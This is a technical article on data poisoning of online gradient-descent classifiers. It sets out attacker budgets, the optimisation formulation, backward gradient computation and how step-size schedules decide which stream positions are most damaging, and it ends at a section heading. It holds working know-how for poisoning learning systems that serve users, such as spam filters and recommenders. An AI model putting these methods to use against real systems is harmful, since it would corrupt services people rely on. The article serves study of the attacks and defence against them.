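# Data poisoning of online gradient-descent learners: the attacker's budget and the placement of edits in the stream

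## Online gradient descent and the attacker who edits its data

Online gradient descent (OGD) trains a predictive model on data that arrives one example at a time. The learner adjusts the model slightly after each example and usually doesn't keep the example. Spam filters, advertising systems and recommenders learn in this or a similar way because their data arrives continuously and its patterns can change. Much of that data comes from the public, and anyone who can alter some of it can alter the model. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The damage depends on how many examples the attacker controls, where they sit in the stream, and how much of the stream the attacker can foresee.

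### How the learner updates

Most of the theory concerns a linear classifier with two classes. In the setup of *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), each example is a pair $(x, y)$. The vector $x$ holds $d$ numbers that describe the item, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. For an email, $x$ might hold the number of times each word occurs, and $y$ might be $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for not spam. The model is a vector $w$ of $d$ weights, and its prediction is the sign of $w^\top x$, the weighted sum of the numbers in $x$.

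The logistic loss measures how badly the model did on one example:

$$\ell(w,(x,y)) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right)$$

The quantity $y\,w^\top x$, known as the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. At a margin of 3 the loss is about 0.05, and at a margin of −3 it is about 3.05. OGD takes one step in the direction that would have lowered this loss:

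$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla\Omega(w_t)\right)$$

Here $t$ is the position in the stream, $w_t$ is the model just before the update on example $(x_t,y_t)$, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The regulariser $\Omega$ is a penalty on large weights, usually $\Omega(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with a fixed constant $\lambda$. The learner starts from $w_0$ and ends at $w_T$ after $T$ examples.

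Working out the two gradients makes the rule easier to read:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t + \eta_t\,\frac{y_t x_t}{1+e^{\,y_t w_t^\top x_t}}$$

The first term shrinks the old weights slightly, so the influence of earlier examples fades. The second pulls the weights toward $y_t x_t$, and the denominator sets the strength of the pull. An example that the model confidently misclassifies, with a margin of −3, pulls at 95% of full strength, while one with a margin of 3 pulls at 5%. The learner therefore reacts most to examples that contradict it, which helps an attacker whose examples are meant to contradict it.

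A batch learner, by contrast, holds a fixed dataset and looks for the $w$ that minimises the average loss plus the regulariser. Shuffling the dataset changes nothing, since the average is the same in any order. Under OGD, each step starts where the previous one ended, so the same examples in a different order generally give a different model, and a change to one example carries through to every later model. OGD uses essentially the same arithmetic as stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ad Click Prediction* that the word "online" indicates that the learner has to predict on a sequence whose examples need not be independent draws from one distribution. Wang and Chaudhuri, however, assume independent draws for the clean part of the stream.

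The remaining choice is the step-size schedule. Wang and Chaudhuri used three schedules. The table gives the values that follow from their settings for one task, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s in a stream of 400 examples with $\lambda = 0.4$.

| Schedule | Rule | $\eta_0$ | Step at example 1 | Step at example 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\eta_0$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Slow decay | $\eta_0/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
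| Fast decay | $\eta_0/(\lambda t)$ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |

A constant step size keeps the learner equally responsive throughout the stream, which suits data that drifts. Slow decay follows the standard theory of OGD. Fast decay lets the model settle early, which makes sense when the regulariser is strong and the data is stable. The learner was correct on more than 90% of test examples under each schedule when trained on a clean stream.

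### What the attacker knows, does and wants

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the model by inserting or modifying training examples. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input to it, as when a spammer misspells a word to get a message past a filter. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes the two by timing, with poisoning during training and evasion during deployment. These phases overlap for an online learner, since the filter may score a message and learn from it an hour later. The attacks still differ in effect, because poisoning can also change how the model classifies inputs that the attacker never touched.

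Knowledge of the learner is separate from knowledge of the stream, though the literature often treats them together. A white-box attacker knows the type of model, the training algorithm, its settings (including the step-size schedule) and any defence in place. A clairvoyant attacker also knows every example in the stream, and their order, in advance. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker is both white-box and clairvoyant. Other work studies attackers who see only past examples. The attacker in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), for example, knows neither the future examples nor the distribution that generates them.

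The edit budget $K$ limits how many edits the attacker may make. In Wang and Chaudhuri's version, the attacker may replace up to $K$ of the $T$ examples, at any positions. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) instead let the attacker insert up to $K$ extra examples. Replacing 40 examples in a stream of 400 gives a poisoning rate of 10%, while inserting 40 gives about 9%, because insertions lengthen the stream instead of removing clean examples.

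Neither version limits how much the attacker changes an example, as long as the learner will accept the result. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) uses a different kind of budget for models that learn one whole dataset after another. It defines the attacker's capability by the number of datasets poisoned, the average squared size of the change to each, and whether the change includes a consistent shift or only adds noise.

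As for what the attacker wants, let $f(w)$ score a model from the attacker's point of view, for instance by its error rate on clean data. Under the semi-online objective the attacker maximises $f(w_T)$, so that only the final model counts. A software firm that trains a spam filter in one pass over a year of user reports, then ships it unchanged inside a mail program, faces an attacker of this kind. Under the fully-online objective the attacker maximises the sum

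$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$$

because people rely on the model at every step. Wang and Chaudhuri's example is a tool that predicts stock prices and keeps learning while traders use it.

The same attack can score very differently under the two objectives. Suppose each model in a run of 400 has an error rate of 5%, and an attack raises the rate to 50% for only the last 10. The semi-online objective rises tenfold, while the fully-online sum rises from 20 to 24.5, an increase of 22.5%.

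The term "fully-online" has different meanings in the 2018 and 2019 papers. In the 2018 paper it refers only to the objective, and the attacker is still clairvoyant. In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues use it for a type of attacker who pursues the summed objective, sees only the past, and can insert examples only at positions fixed beforehand.

Some attackers aim for a specific target model $w^*$ rather than just a high error rate, and they measure success by how close the learner comes to it. In *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), for example, the attacker intercepts the stream and changes it to pull the learner toward such a target.

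### Why the learner needs a feasible set

Counting edits makes sense only if each edit has a limited effect, and the update rule by itself sets no limit, because the pull of an example grows with the length of $x$. Suppose the attacker wants to take the model from $w_t$ to $w^*$ in one step. The example has to supply the displacement $v = w^* - (1-\eta_t\lambda)w_t$. The attacker sends $x = \gamma v$ with the label $+1$, choosing $\gamma$ so that

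$$\frac{\eta_t\,\gamma}{1+e^{\,\gamma\, w_t^\top v}} = 1$$

If $w_t^\top v$ is zero or negative, as it is for every target that points against the current model, a solution exists and lies between $1/\eta_t$ and $2/\eta_t$. At a step size of 0.005, the example must be 200 to 400 times as long as the displacement. No real email would produce such an example, but a learner that doesn't check its inputs will still train on it.

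Targets further along the model's own direction are slightly harder to reach, because the learner barely updates on an example it already classifies correctly. Two examples are enough in this case. The first moves the model far to the opposite side, and the second brings it back to $w^*$. The problem is therefore trivial when the examples are unbounded, since the attacker can produce any final model with two edits at the end of the stream.

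To limit how much one example can change the weights, the learner accepts only examples in a feasible set. Wang and Chaudhuri require every feature to lie between −1 and 1, allow either label, and move any example outside the set to the nearest accepted point. Wang and colleagues discard such examples instead. Under Wang and Chaudhuri's rule, one example changes any single weight by less than the step size $\eta_t$, so at a step size of 0.005 it takes more than 200 examples to raise a weight from 0 to 1. The white-box attacker knows the feasible set and has no reason to submit examples outside it. A smaller set would slow the attacker further, but it would also exclude honest examples and slow the learning. The same trade-off applies to all the more elaborate filters.

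### Learners in service, and attempts to manipulate them

The closest published match to the textbook learner is the system Google used to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement. McMahan and colleagues describe a logistic regression with billions of weights that made many billions of predictions a day. It learned from a stream of clicks and non-clicks, so anyone who clicked on an ad supplied a label. Without the part that sets unneeded weights to zero, its update rule produces exactly the same sequence of models as OGD, although Google also gave each weight its own step size.

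That account dates from 2013. Current systems update much larger neural networks about as often. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), Yandex's music service puts new weights into production every 10 minutes, and a median of 45 minutes passes before a live model has learned from a listener's action. The video platform Kuaishou uses feedback from users to continually train the model that selects its live-stream advertisements, in a system with more than 400 million daily users (*TAGR*, 2026). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns user interactions into a new version of its coding model in about five hours and tests each version before release. These models are all deep networks, so results about linear OGD apply to them only by analogy.

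The best first-hand record of an attack comes from Gmail's spam filter, which combined several components, including a large linear classifier and a deep network. Bursztein (2018), who worked on anti-abuse at Google, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammer groups made at least four large-scale attempts to skew the classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". The episode shows that attackers deliberately attempt poisoning at large scale, but Bursztein does not give the number of false reports or say how far the classifier moved, so the damage per edit is unknown. NIST also mentions campaigns against Gmail, which it dates closer to 2016, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016. It cautions that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over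 the training process.

*The War Against Spam*, an older description of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, suggests why spammers chose that button. Clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" fed the system's learning components, but many users hardly ever looked in their spam folder to correct a mistake, so honest "not spam" reports were scarce. If that was still true in 2017, a modest number of false reports could have made up a large share of the reports of that type, even if they were a tiny share of all mail. A filter that learns quickly from few reports helps an attacker, but Google could not simply make it learn more slowly. A phishing campaign can change its source and content by the hour, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that a useful filter must adapt quickly to relatively few samples.

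### The case for a white-box attacker

None of those spammers had the knowledge that Wang and Chaudhuri assume their attacker has. The usual defence of this assumption is that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy. Wang and Chaudhuri add that attackers can often reconstruct a model's parameters by probing it, and NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a system, and any proposed defence, against the worst case. Researchers also have a practical reason for the assumption. When Wang and colleagues surveyed the alternatives in 2019, they found only one general treatment of an attacker without inside knowledge, and its methods were computationally inefficient.

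These arguments are good reasons to assume that the attacker knows the learner, but much weaker reasons to assume that it knows the future examples in the stream. Probing a filter may reveal its weights, but not the emails that strangers will send tomorrow. Letting the attacker replace any example at any position is also generous, since a spammer can add false reports but cannot rewrite other people's. The model also has no operator who compares today's classifier with yesterday's and withholds the new one if it is worse. Bursztein recommends this check, and Cursor performs it.

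If no clairvoyant white-box attacker can succeed with $K$ edits, no weaker attacker with the same budget and the same permitted edits can either. But when a clairvoyant attacker can succeed, a real one may still need many more edits, or may never succeed.

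## The attack as an optimisation problem

A clairvoyant white-box attacker can work out the result of any edit before making it. OGD involves no chance, so the starting weights, step sizes and examples determine the final model. Wang and Chaudhuri set up the search for the best edits as a constrained optimisation problem. They approximate the solution by replacing the attacker's objective with a smoother one, calculating how a small change to each example would affect it, and using the results to improve the edits step by step.

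### The constrained problem

Let $S^0$ be the original stream, $S$ the stream after the attack, and $\mathcal{F}$ the feasible set. Counting starts at 0, so the learner sees $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_{T-1}$ and ends with the model $w_T$. Under the semi-online objective the attacker solves

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{F}^T} \; f(w_T)$$

subject to

$$\left|\{t : S_t \neq S^0_t\}\right| \le K$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla\ell(w_t,S_t)+\nabla\Omega(w_t)\right), \quad t = 0,\dots,T-1$$

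The first constraint is the edit budget. The second requires the weights to follow the OGD update on the stream, so the attacker chooses examples and the update determines the resulting models. The fully-online objective replaces $f(w_T)$ with $\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$ and keeps the same constraints.

The attacker has to choose both which positions to edit, a discrete problem, and what to put there, a continuous one. In a stream of 400 examples there are about $2\times10^{55}$ ways to pick 40 positions. Wang and Chaudhuri compress each image of a handwritten digit to 50 numbers, so 40 edits leave 2,000 numbers to choose. Each update multiplies features by weights that depend on earlier features, so the final model is a complicated nonlinear function of the stream. A search can easily stop at a local maximum, an attack that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The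 rest of this section mostly takes the positions as given, since the search over positions has its own algorithms.

### Why the batch method does not carry over

The model for this formulation was an attack on batch learners by Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. Their attacker turns an original dataset $D_0$ into $D$ by solving

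$$\min_{D}\; R(\hat w_D) + E(D,D_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat w_D \in \arg\min_{w} O(D,w)$$

Here $O$ is the learner's training objective, $R$ measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants, and $E$ penalises the size of the changes. An edit budget can be added as a limit on how many items of $D$ may differ from $D_0$. The problem is bilevel because one optimisation is nested inside another, and bilevel problems are NP-hard in general.

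Mei and Zhu get round this by requiring the learner's objective to be convex. The inner problem then reduces to its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the minimum. For logistic regression with the regulariser $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ and no separate bias term, they come down to one equation, that the gradient is zero:

$$G(\hat w, D) = -\sum_i \frac{y_i x_i}{1+e^{\,y_i \hat w^\top x_i}} + \mu\hat w = 0$$

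If the attacker nudges $x_i$, the learned weights have to move so that $G$ stays at zero. The implicit function theorem says how far:

$$\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_i} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the learner's objective, and the regulariser guarantees that $H$ has an inverse. The attacker takes a gradient step on the data, retrains the model, and repeats.

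Mei and Zhu tried this on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 word and character frequencies. They aimed to make the filter ignore the word "credit". The attack lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail. It reached the target weights with an effort score of 232, against 390 for setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives the matching gradient for an attacker who maximises the loss on validation data, which also contains an inverse Hessian.

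None of this works on a model that OGD has trained in one pass, because the learner stops when the data runs out, and the gradient over the whole stream is generally not zero at $w_T$. In the three-step example below, the total loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so a batch learner without a regulariser would have no minimum, but OGD ends at a weight of 1.367. The batch equation also leaves out the order of the examples, which affects the weight OGD reaches.

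The online problem is easier in that it has no inner optimisation to solve, since $w_T$ is an explicit, though very long, formula in the examples. It is difficult because a change to $x_t$ affects every model after position $t$.

Optimality conditions exist for sequential learners, but they apply to the whole path of the model. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) treats the learner as a control system, with the model as its state and each example as an input. It uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result of control theory, which adds a second sequence called the co-state. The co-state measures how much a small change to the model at each point on the path would alter the objective over the remaining steps. The controller picks every example and tries to bring a gradient-descent learner with squared loss to a target model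 in the fewest steps.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality. Lessard and colleagues found two paths from the same starting point that satisfy them but take different times. Their numerical optimiser still reached the target in 151, 153 and 259 steps in three test problems, while a greedy rule that brings each next model as close to the target as possible needed 219, 241 and 310. An attacker who looks only one update ahead can therefore waste a good part of the budget.

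### Inverting the validation labels

Classification error is a poor objective for gradient methods because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no predictions, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker also cannot compute the true error rate without knowing the distribution of the data. Wang and Chaudhuri solve both problems in the usual way, by measuring the logistic loss on the attacker's validation set $V$ of 200 clean examples.

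Wang and Chaudhuri point out that maximising that loss can lead to a bad local maximum at the constant classifier, which gives every example the same label. This happens because the logistic loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a single mistake, while a confident correct answer brings it no lower than zero. A model can therefore have a huge average loss while getting half of the examples right.

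On a validation set with one example of each class, the constant classifier below gives both examples a score of +10, and the inverted classifier gets both wrong, each with a margin of −2.

| Model | Margins | Error rate | Average loss | Average inverted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 and −10 | 50% | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| Inverted | −2 and −2 | 100% | 2.13 | −0.13 |

An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the constant classifier, although the inverted one makes twice as many mistakes. Wang and Chaudhuri's remedy, label inversion, is to flip every validation label and then minimise the loss on the flipped set. In terms of the original labels, the attacker maximises

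$$F(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\log\left(1+e^{\,y\,w^\top x}\right)$$

Each validation example can now contribute at most zero to the attacker's score, and its contribution approaches zero as the model becomes confidently wrong about it. Examples that the model still gets right lower the score, and they lower it further when the model is more confident. The attacker therefore gets a high score by making the model wrong about many examples, as the last column of the table shows.

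The inverted objective's second advantage is that it is concave in $w$, so if the attacker could set the weights directly, every local maximum would be global. The ordinary loss is convex in $w$, and gradient ascent on it can end at very different points depending on where it starts. However, the attacker can only set examples, and the long chain of updates between the examples and $w_T$ reintroduces inferior local maxima.

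The formula for label inversion, which Wang and Chaudhuri present as new, has a close predecessor. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) let the attacker choose new labels for the validation data and minimise the loss on them. They thought this made sense only with more than two classes, where an example can be misclassified in several ways. Label inversion is the two-class case with every label changed, and is meant to steer the search away from the constant classifier.

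Recent results on batch learners suggest that an attacker can increase the objective substantially with little further loss of test accuracy. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) inject poisoned points to maximise the ordinary loss on clean training data. On Spambase, adding points equal to 5% of the clean training set cut test accuracy by 26 percentage points. Raising the share to 20% increased the attacker's objective from about 908 to 998, but the drop in accuracy was still only about 27 points.

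From 10% upward, the model's Matthews correlation coefficient was close to zero. This measure is 1 for a perfect classifier, −1 for a fully inverted one, and zero for a constant classifier or random guessing. Because random guessing also scores zero, and the attacker had to split the injected points equally between the two labels, the choice of objective may not be the whole explanation. Still, the extra loss came with almost no extra mistakes.

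### Why altering the features is enough

An edit can change an example's features, its label or both. Labels are awkward for gradient methods because they take only two values, but the attacker can ignore them for this learner. The logistic update depends on an example only through the product $y_t x_t$, so $(x,y)$ and $(-x,-y)$ produce the same update. Flipping the label of $(x,y)$ has the same effect as keeping the label and changing the features to $-x$. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore keep all labels fixed and optimise over the features alone. Lessard and colleagues use the same symmetry for the squared loss.

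The argument needs a feasible set that contains $-x$ whenever it contains $x$. Wang and Chaudhuri's set does, because each feature can take any value from −1 to 1. Real data often lacks this symmetry. Word counts in an email can't be negative, and many models include a constant feature of 1 whose sign the attacker cannot change. In the batch problem of Moreira Costa and colleagues, features run from 0 to 1 and the model has such a constant, so fixing the labels in advance restricts the attacker. Against an online spam filter that checks for negative counts, the attacker would have to consider both labels for each edit.

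### Computing the gradients backward

The attacker now needs the gradient of $F(w_T)$ with respect to each $x_t$. An edit at position $t$ changes $w_{t+1}$ directly, and the change then passes through every later update. Let the matrix $B_t = \partial w_{t+1}/\partial x_t$ describe the direct effect, and let $A_s = \partial w_{s+1}/\partial w_s$ describe how the update on example $s$ passes on a change in the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient is

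$$B_t^\top A_{t+1}^\top A_{t+2}^\top \cdots A_{T-1}^\top \,\nabla F(w_T)$$

For logistic regression all the pieces have simple formulas. Write $m_t = y_t w_t^\top x_t$ for the margin and $s_t = e^{m_t}/(1+e^{m_t})^2$ for the slope term, which is largest, at 1/4, when the margin is zero. With $I$ for the identity matrix, differentiating the update gives

$$\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial w_t} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,I - \eta_t s_t\,x_t x_t^\top$$

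$$\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\eta_t y_t}{1+e^{m_t}}\,I - \eta_t s_t\,x_t w_t^\top$$

and the gradient of the attacker's objective at the end of the stream is

$$\nabla F(w_T) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{-y\,w_T^\top x}}$$

The appendix of Wang and Chaudhuri's paper gives the shrinkage factor in the first of these formulas as $1-2\lambda\eta_t$, which would be correct for the regulariser $\lambda\|w\|^2$. But their stated regulariser is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, which gives $1-\lambda\eta_t$, so the formula above uses this corrected factor. The difference is large over a long stream. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and a constant step size of 0.005, shrinkage alone leaves the first of 400 examples with 45% of its original influence at the end, compared with 20% under the printed factor.

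Computing each gradient from scratch would repeat most of the work, since the chains for neighbouring positions are almost identical. Wang and Chaudhuri compute the shared part once. Let $p_t$ be the gradient of $F(w_T)$ with respect to the model $w_t$. The attacker runs the learner forward, stores all the models, and then works backward from $p_T = \nabla F(w_T)$:

$$p_t = \left(\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial w_t}\right)^{\!\top} p_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial F(w_T)}{\partial x_t} = \left(\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} p_{t+1}$$

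The vector $p_t$ corresponds to the co-state in the control problem. Each backward step multiplies a vector by a $d\times d$ matrix, which takes on the order of $d^2$ operations, so computing all $T$ gradients together takes $O(Td^2)$ time. For 400 examples with 50 features, that is about a million operations. Computing a separate chain for each gradient would take $O(T^2d^2)$ time, or roughly 200 times as many operations in this example.

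For logistic regression the cost can be lower still. The matrices consist of a multiple of the identity plus one product of two vectors, so nobody has to build them. Substituting the formulas gives

$$p_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,p_{t+1} - \eta_t s_t\,(x_t^\top p_{t+1})\,x_t$$

$$\frac{\partial F(w_T)}{\partial x_t} = \eta_t\left[\frac{y_t}{1+e^{m_t}}\,p_{t+1} - s_t\,(x_t^\top p_{t+1})\,w_t\right]$$

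Each line needs only a few passes over $d$ numbers, which brings the backward pass down to $O(Td)$.

The fully-online objective counts every intermediate model, so the one change is that the attacker adds $\nabla F(w_t)$ to $p_t$ at each step of the backward pass. To save time, Wang and Chaudhuri included only every tenth model in the sum.

The attacker then moves each chosen example a short distance in the direction of its gradient and returns any that have left the feasible set to the nearest point inside it. The attacker must repeat both passes after every move, because changing one example alters all the later models and therefore all the gradients.

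The same recursion works for neural networks, but storing every intermediate model becomes the main obstacle. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this storage by running the learner's updates in reverse. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save a few models and rerun parts of the training to recover the others, so memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By changing a small fraction of the training images, they cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

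### A three-step example

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an attacker with a limited number of edits will want to make each one large. Even a stream of three examples shows how much this matters.

Let the model have a single weight, starting at $w_0 = 1$, with a constant step size of 0.5 and no regulariser. All three examples are $x = 1$ with the label $+1$. The update on a clean example is

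$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{0.5}{1+e^{w_t}}$$

and the weight goes from 1 to 1.134, 1.256 and finally 1.367. The attacker has one edit and wants the final weight to be as low as possible. With features confined to the range from −1 to 1, the most damaging replacement at any position is $x=-1$, which amounts to flipping the label.

The direct effect of each example on the weight that follows it, $\partial w_{t+1}/\partial x_t$, is 0.0362, 0.0172 and 0.0025 for the three positions. Later updates shrink these effects: the second multiplies any earlier change by 0.908 and the third by 0.914. The gradient of the final weight is therefore $0.0362\times0.908\times0.914 = 0.030$ for the first example, $0.0172\times0.914 = 0.016$ for the second, and 0.002 for the third. Moving $x$ from 1 to −1 is a change of 2, so a linear forecast of the damage is twice the gradient.

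| Example changed to −1 | Gradient at the clean point | Forecast drop | Final weight | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.962 | 0.405 |
| Second | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.916 | 0.451 |
| Third | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.867 | 0.500 |

Ranking the three positions by gradient gives the reverse of their order by actual damage. The gradients also underestimate the damage, by a factor of about 7 for the first example and about 100 for the third. An attacker who always moves the example with the largest gradient would start with the first one and keep moving it until it reached −1, because its gradient stays the largest. The attacker would therefore use the only edit at the least damaging position.

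In this setting, a correctly labelled example pulls on the model with strength $x/(1+e^{wx})$. A larger $x$ strengthens the pull by making the example longer, but weakens it by raising the margin $wx$. The two effects cancel at a margin of about 1.28. The third example has a margin of 1.256 when it arrives, so a small change to it has almost no effect.

A full reversal, by contrast, changes the pull from $1/(1+e^{w})$ to $-1/(1+e^{-w})$. These differ by exactly 1 whatever the weight is, so reversing any example lowers the next weight by exactly the step size, 0.5. The positions differ in how much of that 0.5 the later updates undo. No updates follow the third example, so reversing it lowers the final weight by the full 0.5.

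The gradient can even have the wrong sign. If the stream contains a fourth copy of the clean example, that copy arrives at a margin of 1.367, beyond the turning point, and the gradient of the final weight with respect to it is −0.009. Gradient ascent on the attacker's objective would therefore increase $x$ to lower the weight. But $x$ is already at 1, the upper limit of the feasible set, so the search never leaves the clean example, even though reversing that example would lower the final weight by the full 0.5.

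Local gradients are thus a reasonable guide to improving an edit already under way, but a poor one for choosing which example to change heavily. How much this weakens the attack in practice depends on the data. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, the best gradient-based attack did more damage than flipping labels at the start, at the end or at random positions. For short streams, the attacker can also guard against a poor choice by trying each flip and rerunning the learner. With 400 examples of 50 features, this takes only about 8 million multiplications. It finds the best single flip, but several edits can interact, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible.

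The same problem is worse in deep networks. Engstrom and colleagues computed exact gradients through standard training routines and found that they were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. The gradients became useful only after the researchers changed the network and its training, for example by widening the layers and scaling down the output, so that the result of training varied more smoothly with the data. Their attack therefore depends on a learner whose training is smooth enough, which an attacker cannot normally arrange.

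### How far from the optimum?

Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, so the damage it achieves is only a lower bound on the most damage $K$ edits can do. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the learner is safe, which would require an upper bound. Two groups have recently tried to find the exact value.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) address nearly the same constrained problem in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. The order of the data is fixed, an edited example replaces the original, and every gradient step is a constraint. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker has changed it, and the sum of these variables may not exceed the budget. A general-purpose solver divides the possibilities into smaller and smaller groups and discards each group that provably cannot beat the best attack found so far.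 For classification, the paper uses the hinge loss because it is piecewise linear, which suits the solver better than the logistic curve.

The method finds true optima, but only for small problems. On a synthetic task with 100 training examples, the solver proved its attack optimal within an hour for up to five label flips, but ran out of time with six or more. It handled more edits on a regression task with 320 medical records, where it found the optimal way to shift 50 of the labels by a limited amount. The attacker's aim in that task was a high training loss throughout the run, which is close to the fully-online objective. When the solver runs out of time, it still gives a valid upper bound on the damage.

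*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) obtains upper bounds with less computation. Starting from the initial weights, the method computes, at each update, a region containing all the weights that any permitted set of edits could produce. Its guarantees are valid but loose, because the region also includes weights that no attack could reach, and this excess accumulates over the updates. On the small tasks of the 2026 experiments, existing methods of this type gave only the trivial guarantee that accuracy would be at least 0%.

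The batch problem is no easier to solve to proven optimality, even though its optimality conditions are available. Moreira Costa and colleagues ran 128 hour-long global searches on eight datasets with at most about 1,400 training examples, and none proved its attack optimal. With the better of their two formulations, the upper bound on the attacker's objective was between 4% and 78% above the best attack they had found. Wang and Chaudhuri's streams of 400 examples, with freely chosen features and dozens of edits, have no comparable upper bound, so the worst-case damage may be higher than the damage they measured.

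## Why the position of an edit matters

For a learner with a single weight and a linear update, an exact formula gives the effect of any edit on the final model, so the attacker can compare positions without a search. Early steps may be larger, which gives early edits more effect at first, but more updates follow them and erase more of that effect. Whether an early or a late edit changes the final model more depends largely on the step-size schedule.

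### The position weight

Suppose the learner has one weight and uses the squared loss $\frac12(wx-y)^2$ instead of the logistic loss, with the same regulariser $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. The gradient is $x(wx-y)+\lambda w$, and the OGD update becomes

$$w_{t+1} = \left(1-\eta_t(\lambda+x_t^2)\right)w_t + \eta_t\,x_t y_t$$

If $x_t^2$ has the same value for every example, the update simplifies. Write $a=\lambda+x^2$ and $z_t=x_ty_t$:

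$$w_{t+1} = (1-a\eta_t)\,w_t + \eta_t z_t$$

The constant $a$ is the curvature of the regularised loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. Part of it comes from the regulariser and the rest from the data. Flipping an example's label reverses the sign of $z_t$ but doesn't change $a$.

With positions counted from 1 (not from 0, as in the optimisation problem), the learner starts at $w_1$ and ends at $w_{T+1}$. Substituting each update into the next gives

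$$w_{T+1} = w_1\prod_{s=1}^{T}(1-a\eta_s) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i z_i, \qquad p_i = \eta_i\prod_{s=i+1}^{T}(1-a\eta_s)$$

$p_i$ is the position weight of example $i$. If the attacker changes $z_i$ by some amount, the final model moves by exactly $p_i$ times that amount. The factor $\eta_i$ is the learner's step size on that example, and the product is the fraction of the example's effect that remains after all later updates.

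The position weights also satisfy

$$a\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i + \prod_{s=1}^{T}(1-a\eta_s) = 1$$

where the product is the share of the starting model that survives to the end. A schedule that reduces the influence of late examples must therefore increase the influence of earlier ones or of the starting model. No schedule makes the learner insensitive to every position unless it also stops the learner from learning.

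### Three schedules over 400 examples

The values in the table are calculated from the formula, using Wang and Chaudhuri's step sizes for the handwritten digits with $T=400$ and $a=2$. They are not experimental results or published figures. The last two columns show the shares of the total weight of all 400 examples that fall on the first 40 and on the last 40.

| Schedule | Weight of example 1 | Example 200 | Example 400 | First 40 | Last 40 |
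|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.005 | 0.00009 | 0.00067 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 34% |
| Slow decay, $0.1/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.00005 | 0.00067 | 0.005 | 0.4% | 34% |
| Fast decay, $0.25/t$ | 0.0141 | 0.00088 | 0.0006 | 30% | 5% |

Under the constant schedule all steps are the same size, so an example's position matters only because later updates shrink its effect. Each update removes 1% of the effect of every earlier example, so after 399 updates 1.8% of the first example's effect is left. The last example has about 55 times as much effect as the first.

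With slow decay, the last example weighs about 103 times as much as the first, even though the first example's step is 20 times as large. This imbalance is worse than with constant steps because the other early steps are large too. The 400 steps add up to about 3.9, compared with 2 for the constant schedule, and together they cut the effect of the first example by a factor of about 2,060. Dividing by the 20-fold advantage in step size leaves 103.

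Fast decay of the step size reverses the order, so early examples outweigh late ones. The first step is 400 times as large as the last, and later updates reduce the first example's effect only about 18-fold, so the first example weighs about 23 times as much as the last. Only the first few examples have a large advantage. Example 200 weighs 1.4 times as much as the last example, and the first 40 examples together weigh less than six times as much as the last 40.

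The results match Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, where semi-online attacks mostly edited the end of the stream under the first two schedules and the start under fast decay.

### When steps fall as c/t

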